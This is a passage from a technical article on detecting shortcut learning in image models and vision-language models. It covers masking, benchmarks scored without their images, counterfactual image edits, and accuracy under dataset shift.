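
Networks trained and tested with the whole rectangle missing still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple statistical model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60. The image borders therefore carry more information about pneumonia than that model got from those three facts. These scores don't show what the information is. It could be a tube, a text marker, the patient's build or something else.

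The networks trained on full images, which are the ones a hospital might use, did better on images with the lungs removed than on images with only the lungs. This held for all five conditions. With the lungs cut out along their outline, the networks' AUC for pneumonia, fluid and one kind of collapse was near or below 0.5. No one could have inferred these results from the ordinary test score.

Sourget and colleagues tested whether the masked images still showed signs of disease by giving a radiology resident with five years' experience 75 images, three for each combination of condition and version. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the masking had removed only the lungs. This supports the view that the networks used cues a doctor would not, but the comparison is unfair because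 the resident had not practised on tens of thousands of X-rays without lungs, and a count of cases found is not comparable with an AUC. The resident also found some of the unmasked images hard to judge without knowing the direction of the X-ray.

A test on 22,004 X-rays from another collection is harder to interpret. Networks trained without the rectangle had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58, as expected if their cues were specific to PadChest. But networks trained on only the lungs did little better, at 0.53 to 0.60. Both groups were tested on full images, which neither had seen in training, and the low scores may be mostly due to that mismatch rather than the change of hospital.

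The same design gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. In a set of 1,345 retinal photographs, networks trained and tested on only the disc reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 on full images and 0.58 with the disc removed. Removing a rectangle around the disc lowered the AUC to 0.44, no better than guessing. So the useful information was mostly where doctors look for it, though these scores don't show which feature of the disc the networks used.

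### Benchmarks with the pictures taken away

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and produces a written answer. The crudest way to mask the picture is to leave it out and ask only the question. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA, that pair a short case history with medical images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) did it with ten collections of questions and averaged the results of five models.

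| Questions | Model | Accuracy with pictures | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA cases | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM cases | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 NEJM cases that clinicians judged to need the picture | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions) | Five-model average | 43% | 41% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | Five-model average | 74% | 61% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | Five-model average | 84% | 9% |
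| DocVQA (scanned documents) | Five-model average | 89% | 12% |

GPT-5's 86.6% on JAMA is a badly misleading measure of how well it interprets medical images, since it scores nearly as high without them. Even on the 175 questions that supposedly need the image, it scored well above the 20% expected from guessing when the image was removed. Much of that accuracy came from clues in the wrong options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant answers from other questions, accuracy without images fell to 20%.

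Ahmed and colleagues explain why an average score can miss this. Let Q be the question, V the picture and A the answer. If the penalty is the usual one for training language models, the best model that ignores pictures has an expected loss L that exceeds the best possible by

$$L_{\text{text only}}-L_{\text{best}}=I(A;V\mid Q).$$

The right side is the information the picture adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly gives away the answer, this information is close to zero, and a model that doesn't use the picture gets almost the best possible score. As with the stars and moons, adding more questions of the same kind won't help.

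Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Mirage*. They trained a small text-only language model, which cannot process images, on 100,000 ReXVQA questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the large vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Newer models can make the problem worse by scoring higher without the visual input. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), Zhang, Hwang and colleagues withheld the videos from a benchmark called VideoMMMU, where random guessing earns 9.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.7%, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 61.1%. A rise in the benchmark score may therefore reflect better guessing from text. However, models do not always do well without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40–69% of the original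 questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it.

Removing questions that models can answer without the image does not always change model rankings much. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and removed 40.7% because models could often answer them from the text. They also removed questions that were too easy or faulty. The average score fell by 20.3%, but the ranking of 27 models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.98). Asadi and colleagues found that rankings changed on two of three benchmarks after a stricter filter, but they compared only three models with fairly similar scores. The two results are compatible, since models with similar scores can swap places without much lowering the correlation across 27 models whose scores vary widely.

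The stricter filter drops every question that at least one model answers correctly without the picture, even by a lucky guess. With five options per question, three models guessing at random would eliminate 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so luck could account for a large part of the 74% removed from MedXpertQA-MM. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule with five models, and it flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% expected from independent random guessing. The surviving questions are also unusually hard, because every model got them wrong from the text. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, which is worse than guessing, so the drop doesn't measure how much of its score came from text.

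High accuracy without pictures also doesn't prove that a model ignores them when it has them, so removing the pictures tests the benchmark better than it tests the model. The model may use both sources, like the either-cue rule. Gu and colleagues provide some evidence on this. In 40 NEJM questions, they replaced the picture with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the pictures would have kept its old answers and scored at most 16.7%, so GPT-5 must have been using the pictures much of the time.

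The wording of the prompt also affects the score. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 NEJM questions with the images removed because it often refused to answer. Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Otherwise, a model that often refuses will appear to have found no clues in the text.

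### Black pixels are also a picture

Most models are not trained on photographs with parts blacked out, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) shows that blacking out pixels can bias the test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces one of the paper's examples, a picture of a flatworm with various squares removed. Whichever squares were missing, a ResNet-50 gave a wrong label such as "jigsaw puzzle" or "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares resembles.

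This weakens one of the chest X-ray results. Sourget and colleagues compared a full-image network's internal representations of masked and unmasked versions of an X-ray. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.90 with the lungs removed and 0.76 with only the lungs left. The lungs-only images changed the representations more, so their low AUCs may partly reflect how unusual the images looked. That is a much poorer explanation for a high AUC on images without lungs, because looking unusual gives the network no obvious way to tell sick patients from healthy ones.

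The simplest control is to mask an area of the same size elsewhere. If masking the legs lowers the score by 20 points and masking an equal area of pavement lowers it by 15, only about five points of the drop are specific to the legs. Trying several fills, such as grey, blur and the image's average colour, shows whether the result depends on the mask being black. Retraining on masked images makes them familiar to the model, but it also produces a different model. Realistic edits avoid leaving a hole in the image.

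Vision transformers divide an image into patches, so a tester can leave some patches out instead of painting over them. In the flatworm example, a small transformer tested this way kept its original answer or gave another reasonable one. However, the tester has to remove the patches before the network mixes information between them. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) dropped 75% of the patches after that stage, and two models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on questions about which objects were present. They note that the remaining patches may already have contained information from the missing ones.

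### Shapes left by the mask

A model can score well on masked images by using the mask's outline. Blacking out the lungs along their exact borders leaves their shape visible, and the gap between them indicates the heart's approximate size.

In the glaucoma experiments, Sourget and colleagues took the networks trained without the optic disc and enlarged the black hole only in images of eyes with glaucoma. The AUC rose, so the networks were responding to the size of the hole. For networks trained on only the disc, the smallest enlargement of the cut-out raised the AUC to 1.0. Doctors look at the proportions of structures within the disc, and its size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The disc-only result is less clear, because a larger cut-out also reveals a ring of retina that the networks had not seen in training.

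Lan and colleagues asked vision-language models whether an object was in a picture, before and after blacking out the object either along its exact outline or with a rectangle. One model, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered "yes" for 96% of the original images, 90% of those with the object blacked out along its outline, and 74% of those with a rectangle blacked out. The rectangle hides the object's silhouette but also some of its surroundings, so the difference between the two methods could come from either. "Yes" can also be a reasonable answer when the silhouette is still visible. A person who saw a glove-shaped black patch on a baseball player's hand would probably say there was a glove.

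A rectangular mask reveals less about the object than an outline does, but its size and position still vary with the object. *A convolutional neural network-based system to prevent patient misidentification in FDG-PET examinations* avoids this by applying the same mask, based on a typical patient, to everyone. The mask's shape reveals nothing about the individual, though it will fit unusual bodies badly. A tester can also measure how much the masks reveal by training a model on the blank mask shapes alone. If that model reached an AUC of 0.70 for pneumonia, a score of 0.74 on images with the lung rectangle removed would be much less remarkable. Sourget and colleagues report no such check.

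### Disease outside the outline

Even a perfect lung outline doesn't contain every sign of chest disease. An enlarged heart lies between the lungs, and fluid collects around them, so a network that recognises either condition with the lungs hidden may be using the same signs a doctor would. The outlines can also be inaccurate. Sourget and colleagues discarded those with poor quality scores, but one image shown to the resident still had an inaccurate mask.

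A larger mask reduces this problem. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) trained networks on lungs cut out with a narrow or a wide margin. The narrow margin made the networks worse at detecting abnormalities, and the wide one recovered part of the loss by keeping the areas next to the lungs. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) defines a larger region that encloses both lungs and the heart, extends below the lungs and has a margin all round.

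Enlarging the mask gradually is more informative than choosing one size. If a network succeeds without the lungs by using fluid or inflamed tissue just outside their outline, a slightly larger mask should eliminate most of that success. In Sourget and colleagues' experiment, the largest drop in performance for most conditions came only when the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above chance until the mask covered the entire X-ray. Signs of disease near the lungs can't easily explain these results, so at least some of the networks' cues must lie farther out.

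## Editing and generating images to isolate a cause

Image-editing software can cover a pedestrian's legs with the front of a parked car without changing the rest of the street, whereas a mask would leave a blank patch. The tester then has two believable photographs that, if the edit worked, differ in one respect.

### One change, two outputs

In a matched-pair test, the tester takes an image x, makes a copy x′ with one attribute changed, and runs the model f on both. Over n such pairs, the flip rate is the share in which the prediction changes:

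$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')\big].$$

As with a mask, any difference between the two outputs comes from the changed pixels. A breakdown by group cannot isolate the cause this way, because the groups may differ in other ways, as the people with hidden and visible ankles did in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' study. In a matched pair, the person, the street and the light stay the same, though the edit may have changed something the tester did not mean to change.

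Matched pairs also make small samples more informative. Suppose a detector misses two of 20 pedestrians, then misses the same two and seven others after an editor puts a car in front of all 20 pedestrians' legs. The same counts from two unrelated groups of 20 would be weak evidence of a difference. In the matched pairs, however, all seven changes are in the same direction. If edits were as likely to help as to hurt, the probability of that would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%.

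The flip rate alone can mislead because it counts changes in both directions, so losses and gains need separate counts. If, among 200 people, an edit makes a detector miss 30 it had found and find 30 it had missed, the flip rate is 30% but the miss rate doesn't change.

When an edit changes the correct answer, a model is at fault if its prediction stays the same. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They then asked five vision-language models from early 2025 to count the legs. The models had answered every question about a set of unmodified pictures correctly, but they were right about the extra-legged animals only 2.12% of the time. A model can get full marks on ordinary photographs of dogs by recognising the animal and answering "four" from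 memory.

### Tennis rackets without players

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes an early example of the method, using an image classifier trained on COCO, where about 99% of the pictures with a tennis racket also show a person. The classifier recognised 86.6% of rackets when a person was present and 41.2% when nobody was. With a 99-to-1 mix, the overall rate is 0.99 × 86.6 + 0.01 × 41.2 = 86.1%, so the average almost completely hides the lower rate on pictures without people.

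The breakdown isn't conclusive either. Rackets without people are so rare in COCO that the researchers had to add images from Google Images to bring small groups up to at least 30 pictures. Part of the 45-point gap may therefore come from the added images being a different kind of photograph, such as a racket in a shop listing. A group of 30 also has a Hoeffding margin of 25 points.

The matched-pair test avoids the change of source. Plumb and colleagues took pictures containing both a racket and people, and covered the people with grey boxes, leaving the racket visible. The model's prediction changed 63% of the time.

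The SPIRE method then repeated this test for about 2,700 pairs of object types and found 29 in which removing one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. Some of these would have been hard to guess from the training data. The classifier relied on people to recognise toothbrushes, although people are no more common in toothbrush pictures than in all pictures (54% in both cases). It also relied on a negative association between cats and ties, which rarely appear together.

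Conversely, models do not always rely on strong correlations in their training data. In a separate experiment, the researchers built training sets with strong correlations between 13 pairs of objects, but for five of the pairs the resulting models showed little sign of relying on the correlation. A tester who looks only for correlations in the training data will therefore miss some shortcuts and suspect others that the model never learned.

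### Taking out a pacemaker

A grey box is a clumsy way to remove a thin tube that crosses a patient's chest. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, used a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by starting from noise and removing a little at a time. Their method, FastDiME, removes a pacemaker from an X-ray as follows:

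1. It adds noise to the X-ray, enough to blur the details but not to erase the patient's anatomy.
2. It removes the noise in small steps. At each step, a separate classifier trained to recognise pacemakers pushes the picture towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original.
3. Halfway through, it starts to mark the pixels that have changed substantially and to restore the rest from the original.

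If x is the original, x′ the edited picture and M a mask equal to 1 where the change is large and 0 elsewhere, the third step replaces x′ with

$$M\cdot x'+(1-M)\cdot x,$$

with a matching amount of noise added to x. Reversing the target in step 2 adds a pacemaker instead.

To check that such edits measure reliance on a shortcut, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on datasets in which they varied its strength. In the most biased set, every patient with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker, compared with 75% or 50% in the others. The researchers did the same with collapsed lungs and chest drains, and with malignant skin lesions and the rulers that sometimes appear beside them.

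Each classifier was evaluated on three test sets. The first had the same correlation between disease and shortcut as the classifier's training data. The second was balanced, with every combination of disease and shortcut equally common. The third was an edited copy of the second, with the shortcut removed from images that had it and added to images that didn't.

| Disease and shortcut | Sick training cases with the shortcut | AUC, same correlation | AUC, balanced | AUC, edited | Average change in output after the edit |
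|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
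| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The same-correlation test ranks the heart models exactly backwards. The model that relies most on pacemakers scores 0.98, and the one that relies on them least scores 0.72. The balanced set reveals the problem but doesn't identify its cause. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to carry a text marker, a model that relies on the marker would lose accuracy on the balanced set in the same way.

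The AUC on the edited set adds little information, since swapping every pacemaker in a balanced set leaves it balanced. The last column adds more by comparing a model's output on each picture with its output on the edited copy. For the most biased heart model, the output changed by 0.36 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even the model trained without the correlation had its output change by 0.12, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. This is probably a general sensitivity to editing rather than reliance on pacemakers. The 75% model's output changed only slightly more, by 0.15, but removing a pacemaker consistently lowered it, by 0.14 on average.

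Adding a chest drain raised the most biased model's output by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The small effect of removal is puzzling because the fall in AUC from 0.98 to 0.65 suggests that this model relied heavily on drains or on something that accompanies them. The edits may have left traces of the tubes, or the model may also have used another cue. Either way, a small change after an edit is poor evidence that a model does not use the attribute.

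### Street scenes made to order

Editing requires a suitable photograph, which may not exist for rare conditions. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2023) describes a chain of programs that generates pictures of cars. The programs cut a car out of a photograph, repaint it, turn it to a chosen angle, set its size and position, and paint a background from a written description. The researchers then looked for combinations of attributes on which a detector kept failing across 16 random seeds. The seed controls unspecified details, so an error that persists across seeds is more likely to come from the chosen combination.

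The detector FCOS labelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus with all 16 seeds, but when the car was larger, it was right with 13 of the 16. It labelled a purple coupe turned to −80° as a suitcase with all 16 seeds, but at −70° it labelled the coupe as a car with all 16. In these examples, the seed changed only the background, and all 16 pictures contained the same generated car. A flaw in that car would recur in every picture, so these are not 16 independent failures.

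The follow-up, BEV2EGO, can put one car in front of another. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) placed two cars on a map, calculated how the cars would look to a driver, and used an image generator to add the surroundings. They made 1,200 scenes with nine seeds each, varying the cars' position, angle, type, colour and size as well as the road and background. The generator's text prompts can also specify conditions such as snow.

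Their score for a scene is based on the detector's confidence that a car is there. With x₁ to x₉ as the nine pictures and b_k as the detector's rectangles that overlap the car enough, it is

$$1-\operatorname*{median}_{j}\Big(\max_k\,p(\text{car}\mid x_j,b_k)\Big).$$

A score of 0 is perfect. Because the score is based on a median, a detector does badly only if its confidence is low in at least five of the nine pictures. The researchers averaged the score over all the scenes, expressed it as a percentage, and compared it with mean average precision on COCO.

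| Detector | COCO score (higher is better) | Generated-scene score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 11.2 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 |

YOLOv5x6 led on COCO but came third on the generated scenes, well behind a Faster R-CNN model that scores seven points lower on COCO. The reason is unclear, but several differences could contribute. COCO's score covers many kinds of object, while the generated scenes test only cars. The generated-scene score also depends on raw confidence and ignores false alarms, so it favours detectors that tend to report high confidence. YOLOv5x6 was trained on images 1,280 pixels wide, while the published examples of generated scenes are 170 to 512 pixels wide.

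### The same pose in a different coat

People are harder to generate than cars because every limb has to be where the tester wants it. In *Are Pose Estimators Ready for the Open World?*, Kister, Sárándi and colleagues (2024) built an image generator that takes a three-dimensional pose as input. They used it to test pose estimators, which work out from a photograph where a person's joints are in space.

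Both pictures in a pair use the same pose and the same starting noise, and their written descriptions differ in one item, such as a T-shirt or a parka. Software then checks whether the requested attribute is present and the pose is right, and discards the pair if either picture fails. An estimate counts as degraded if

$$L_{\text{changed}}>L_{\text{base}}+50\text{ mm},$$

where L is the error of the worst joint. The researchers used 1,500 poses and tested nine estimators, six of which appear here:

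| Estimator | Average joint error on base pictures | Degraded, all attributes | Degraded, clothing | Degraded, fabric pattern | Degraded, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLF-L | 92.0 mm | 18.5% | 22.6% | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| HMR 2.0 | 102.4 mm | 10.2% | 15.8% | 10.8% | 7.6% |
| SMPLer-X-H32 | 104.8 mm | 12.7% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 10.5% |
| BEDLAM-CLIFF | 113.1 mm | 18.7% | 23.4% | 19.4% | 15.5% |
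| PyMAF-X | 115.8 mm | 10.2% | 14.6% | 10.6% | 8.5% |
| SPIN | 122.5 mm | 20.7% | 29.1% | 29.3% | 17.4% |

Of the nine estimators, NLF-L is the most accurate on the base pictures but the third most sensitive. PyMAF-X's average error is 24 mm higher, but its estimates get worse just over half as often.

Some loss of accuracy from clothing is reasonable, since a long coat hides the limbs. Errors caused by fabric patterns are harder to excuse, because a floral shirt covers no more of the body than a plain one. Changing the pattern still degraded 29.3% of SPIN's estimates.

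These percentages probably overstate the effect of the attributes. The measure counts estimates that get worse and ignores those that get better, so random differences between the two pictures also raise it. Comparing pairs with identical descriptions but different starting noise would give a baseline. The overstatement matters less when comparing estimators, because they all ran on the same pictures.

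### When the edit itself causes the failure

The main objection to all these tests is that the model may be reacting to a flaw in the edit. Realistic edits don't rule this out, because an edit can look realistic and still change the wrong thing. *What Do They See?* (2026), a study of driving models, removes objects from street scenes one at a time and fills the gaps realistically. It is too optimistic in arguing that changes in the output can therefore be interpreted as responses to the missing object and not to artefacts.

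Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, added one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, and four existing models then gave higher probabilities for other diseases too. The researchers conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. However, an enlarged heart unintentionally appeared in 35–50% of the images for most of the other diseases, and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs. A model that reports an enlarged heart in such an image may therefore be right, rather than relying on a shortcut.

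Street scenes have similar problems. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that a removed object's shadow or reflection can still reveal that it was there, and uses an editor that can erase those too. Editing whole people is also unreliable. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that, on 100 full-body photographs, one general-purpose editor tended to change too much and sometimes cropped the picture, while another often failed to change age or gender. An editor that changes too much could easily alter a pedestrian's height or coat while hiding the legs.

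People can check edited images by eye. For *SparseWAM* (2026), two annotators inspected every edited driving image to confirm that the requested change was complete, that the road, viewpoint and other road users were unchanged, and that there were no visible artefacts. Software can do part of this work. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the target region and very little outside it. Neither check rules out changes too subtle for people or software to detect, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge about their own X-rays.

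A control edit tests the model's reaction directly. Across all the object pairs Plumb and colleagues tried, grey boxes changed the prediction only 10.0% of the time on average, compared with at least 40% for the 29 pairs they singled out. This makes it unlikely that the boxes alone explain the results. But people tend to fill more of a picture than many other objects, so a box of the same size elsewhere in the picture would be a fairer control.

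Another option is to repeat the test with a different generator, since two unrelated generators are unlikely to make the same mistakes. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this for 1,306 edited scenes, and its main finding held. The SCROD paper instead argues that an error specific to one detector can't come from the generator, because the other detectors handle the same pictures well. Their success shows that the car is recognisable, but it doesn't rule out an artefact that affects only one detector.

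The most convincing check is to compare edited pictures with real ones. BEV2EGO pasted real cars in front of each other in 600 frames and measured how detection declined as more of the rear car was hidden. These measurements had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those from the generated scenes. This supports the results on occlusion, but not those on colour, weather or angle.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one make of scanner and used a generative model to redraw the test X-rays as if they came from another. They then compared the change in performance on the redrawn images with the change on real X-rays from the second scanner. The correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for sharpening the image, the best of the simple alterations. For mammograms, the redrawn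 images gave a correlation of 0.69 and understated the drop in performance.

The correlation of 0.93 pools 18 results, nine for a switch of scanner that lowered performance and nine for the opposite switch, which raised it. A test that only got the direction right would already produce a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings agree on which of two items is higher, was 0.49. If both rankings completely separated the two sets of nine but the order within each set was random, 81 of the 153 possible comparisons would agree and the other 72 would cancel out on average, giving a τ of 0.53. The scanner experiment is therefore good evidence that edits can predict which change of scanner will lower performance, but little evidence that they can predict which classifier will be most robust to it.

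### Choosing what to vary

All of these tests start with a list of attributes. SPIRE searched 2,700 pairs automatically, but it covered only the kinds of object that annotators had already outlined in COCO, so it could not have detected that a classifier relied on a photographer's watermark. FastDiME needs examples with and without a pacemaker to train the classifier that guides the edit. Stammel and colleagues needed images from the second scanner, though not diagnoses for them, to train their generator. Automated subgroup discovery can suggest candidate attributes, such as the pacemakers in the cluster of X-rays with low accuracy, and an edit can then test whether the model relies on them.

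Editing one named attribute may change several features at once. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) lists nine features to edit when changing a person's apparent sex in a photograph, including facial hair, jawline, skin texture and hairline. If a classifier's answer flips after such an edit, at least one of those features caused it, but finding out which would require more image pairs that change the features one at a time.

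## Testing on data from other places

Photographs from a second city or hospital differ from the training images in many ways at once, and the tester does not have to choose those differences beforehand, as they do when editing images. With correct labels for the new images, the tester can run the unchanged model on them and compare its score with its standard test score. Some of these comparisons have exposed serious faults, but others provide the best evidence in favour of standard test scores.

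### Collecting ImageNet a second time

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the steps by which ImageNet's creators had collected their test images. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in about the same years. They then paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed a given object, following the original instructions. On the resulting 10,000 images they ran models from a decade of research:

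| Model | Original test images | New test images |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors (an older method without a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% |

Every model in the table lost between 10 and 13 points, but the order hardly changed. Across all the models, a straight line fits the results well:

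$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2\%.$$

A gain of ten points on the old images therefore went with a gain of about eleven on the new ones.

Chance can't explain the drop, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one percentage point. Researchers had compared their models on the same test images for years, so they might have tuned the models to those images. If that explained the recent models' high scores, their advantage over older models should have shrunk on the new images, but it grew slightly. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder.

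The researchers had evidence that small choices in collecting images greatly affect accuracy. For each image, they recorded the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its class. This share averaged 73% in the main version of the new test set, close to the 71% for the original images. They also built a version from the images that workers picked most often, with an average share of 93%, and the models scored 2.1 points higher on it than on the original test set. Average accuracy differed by 14 points between the two new versions, even though both came from the same pool of photographs and the researchers had removed wrongly labelled images from both.

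The main version was harder even though workers had picked its images about as often as the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a bias in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each image, so the measured share depended partly on luck. If a pool contains many unclear pictures, some will get eight votes out of ten by luck, and the chosen images will be less clear than their shares suggest. When the team took new measurements and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

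The standard score predicted very well which model would do better on the new images, but it was a poor guide to how accurate each would be, even though the people who collected the images had carefully tried to make them equivalent to the originals. The lower scores did not reveal a particular fault. Recht and colleagues suggest that object size, photo filters or unusual poses made the new images harder, but they did not find out which.

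### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in other kinds of shifted data. They trained many models on one source, varying the design, settings, training length and number of images. They tested each model on held-out images from that source and on shifted data, then plotted it as a point, with standard accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical.

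Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale the points often fall close to a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\approx u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{standard accuracy})+v.$$

If u is 1 and v is −0.5, a model with 84% standard accuracy gets 69% on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% gets 93%. The better model loses fewer percentage points, although both accuracies fall by the same amount on the probit scale.

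| Training source | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

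R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. Most of these values are very high, but the last is not.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each classifier has one level of skill s, and each image one level of difficulty, with difficulties following a bell curve of mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, through the bell-curve function Φ, the accuracy is

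$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

On the probit scale, this is a straight-line function of s for any test set, so plotting models' accuracies on one test set against their accuracies on another also gives a line. Shortcuts break the assumption that each picture has a single level of difficulty. For example, a picture of a pedestrian with hidden legs is hard for a detector that depends on legs and easy for one that doesn't.

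Where models' standard and shifted scores follow a rising line, the model with the best standard score also does best on the shifted data. A training method that raises both scores may only have moved the model along that line. To support a claim of robustness, the method has to raise the shifted score above what the line predicts from the standard score. If several shifts from a source follow a line, Miller and colleagues think it reasonable to expect the same of similar shifts.

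Models can share a systematic fault even when their scores on the standard test set and on images from a new source fall along a line. If 200 detectors all missed everyone in a wheelchair, their scores in a city with many wheelchair users would drop together and could still form a line. The line is also little help in comparing models with nearly equal scores, such as copies of one network that differ only in their random seed. Drawing it requires labelled images from the new source, which the tester could use to measure a model's accuracy there directly.

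Miller and colleagues also found shifts where accuracy on the standard test set and accuracy on the new data did not have a linear relationship. One example is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue in which a model has to detect tumours. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and the new test images came from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that scored 95% on the standard test set scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images. The spread was still large after each model's results were averaged over ten training runs.

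### Searching for images on which better models do worse

Even a good line describes an average over all the shifted images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether that average contains large subsets on which the relation runs the other way, so that models with better standard scores do worse. Their search method, OODSelect, works as follows:

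1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same source, and record each model's standard accuracy.
2. Run every model on every shifted image and record whether the answer is right.
3. Fix a subset size S, and search for the S images on which the models' accuracies have the lowest correlation with their standard accuracies.

With a for the list of standard accuracies and b(s) for the accuracies on a selection s, both on the probit scale, the search solves

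$$\min_{s}\ \operatorname{corr}\big(a,\,b(s)\big)\quad\text{with exactly } S \text{ images selected}.$$

There are too many subsets to try every one, so the program gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty that keeps their total near S.

Salaudeen and colleagues treat a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a real reversal. The table shows the largest subset they report for each dataset, with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models.

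| Shifted data | Images or texts | Largest subset | Correlation, all | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
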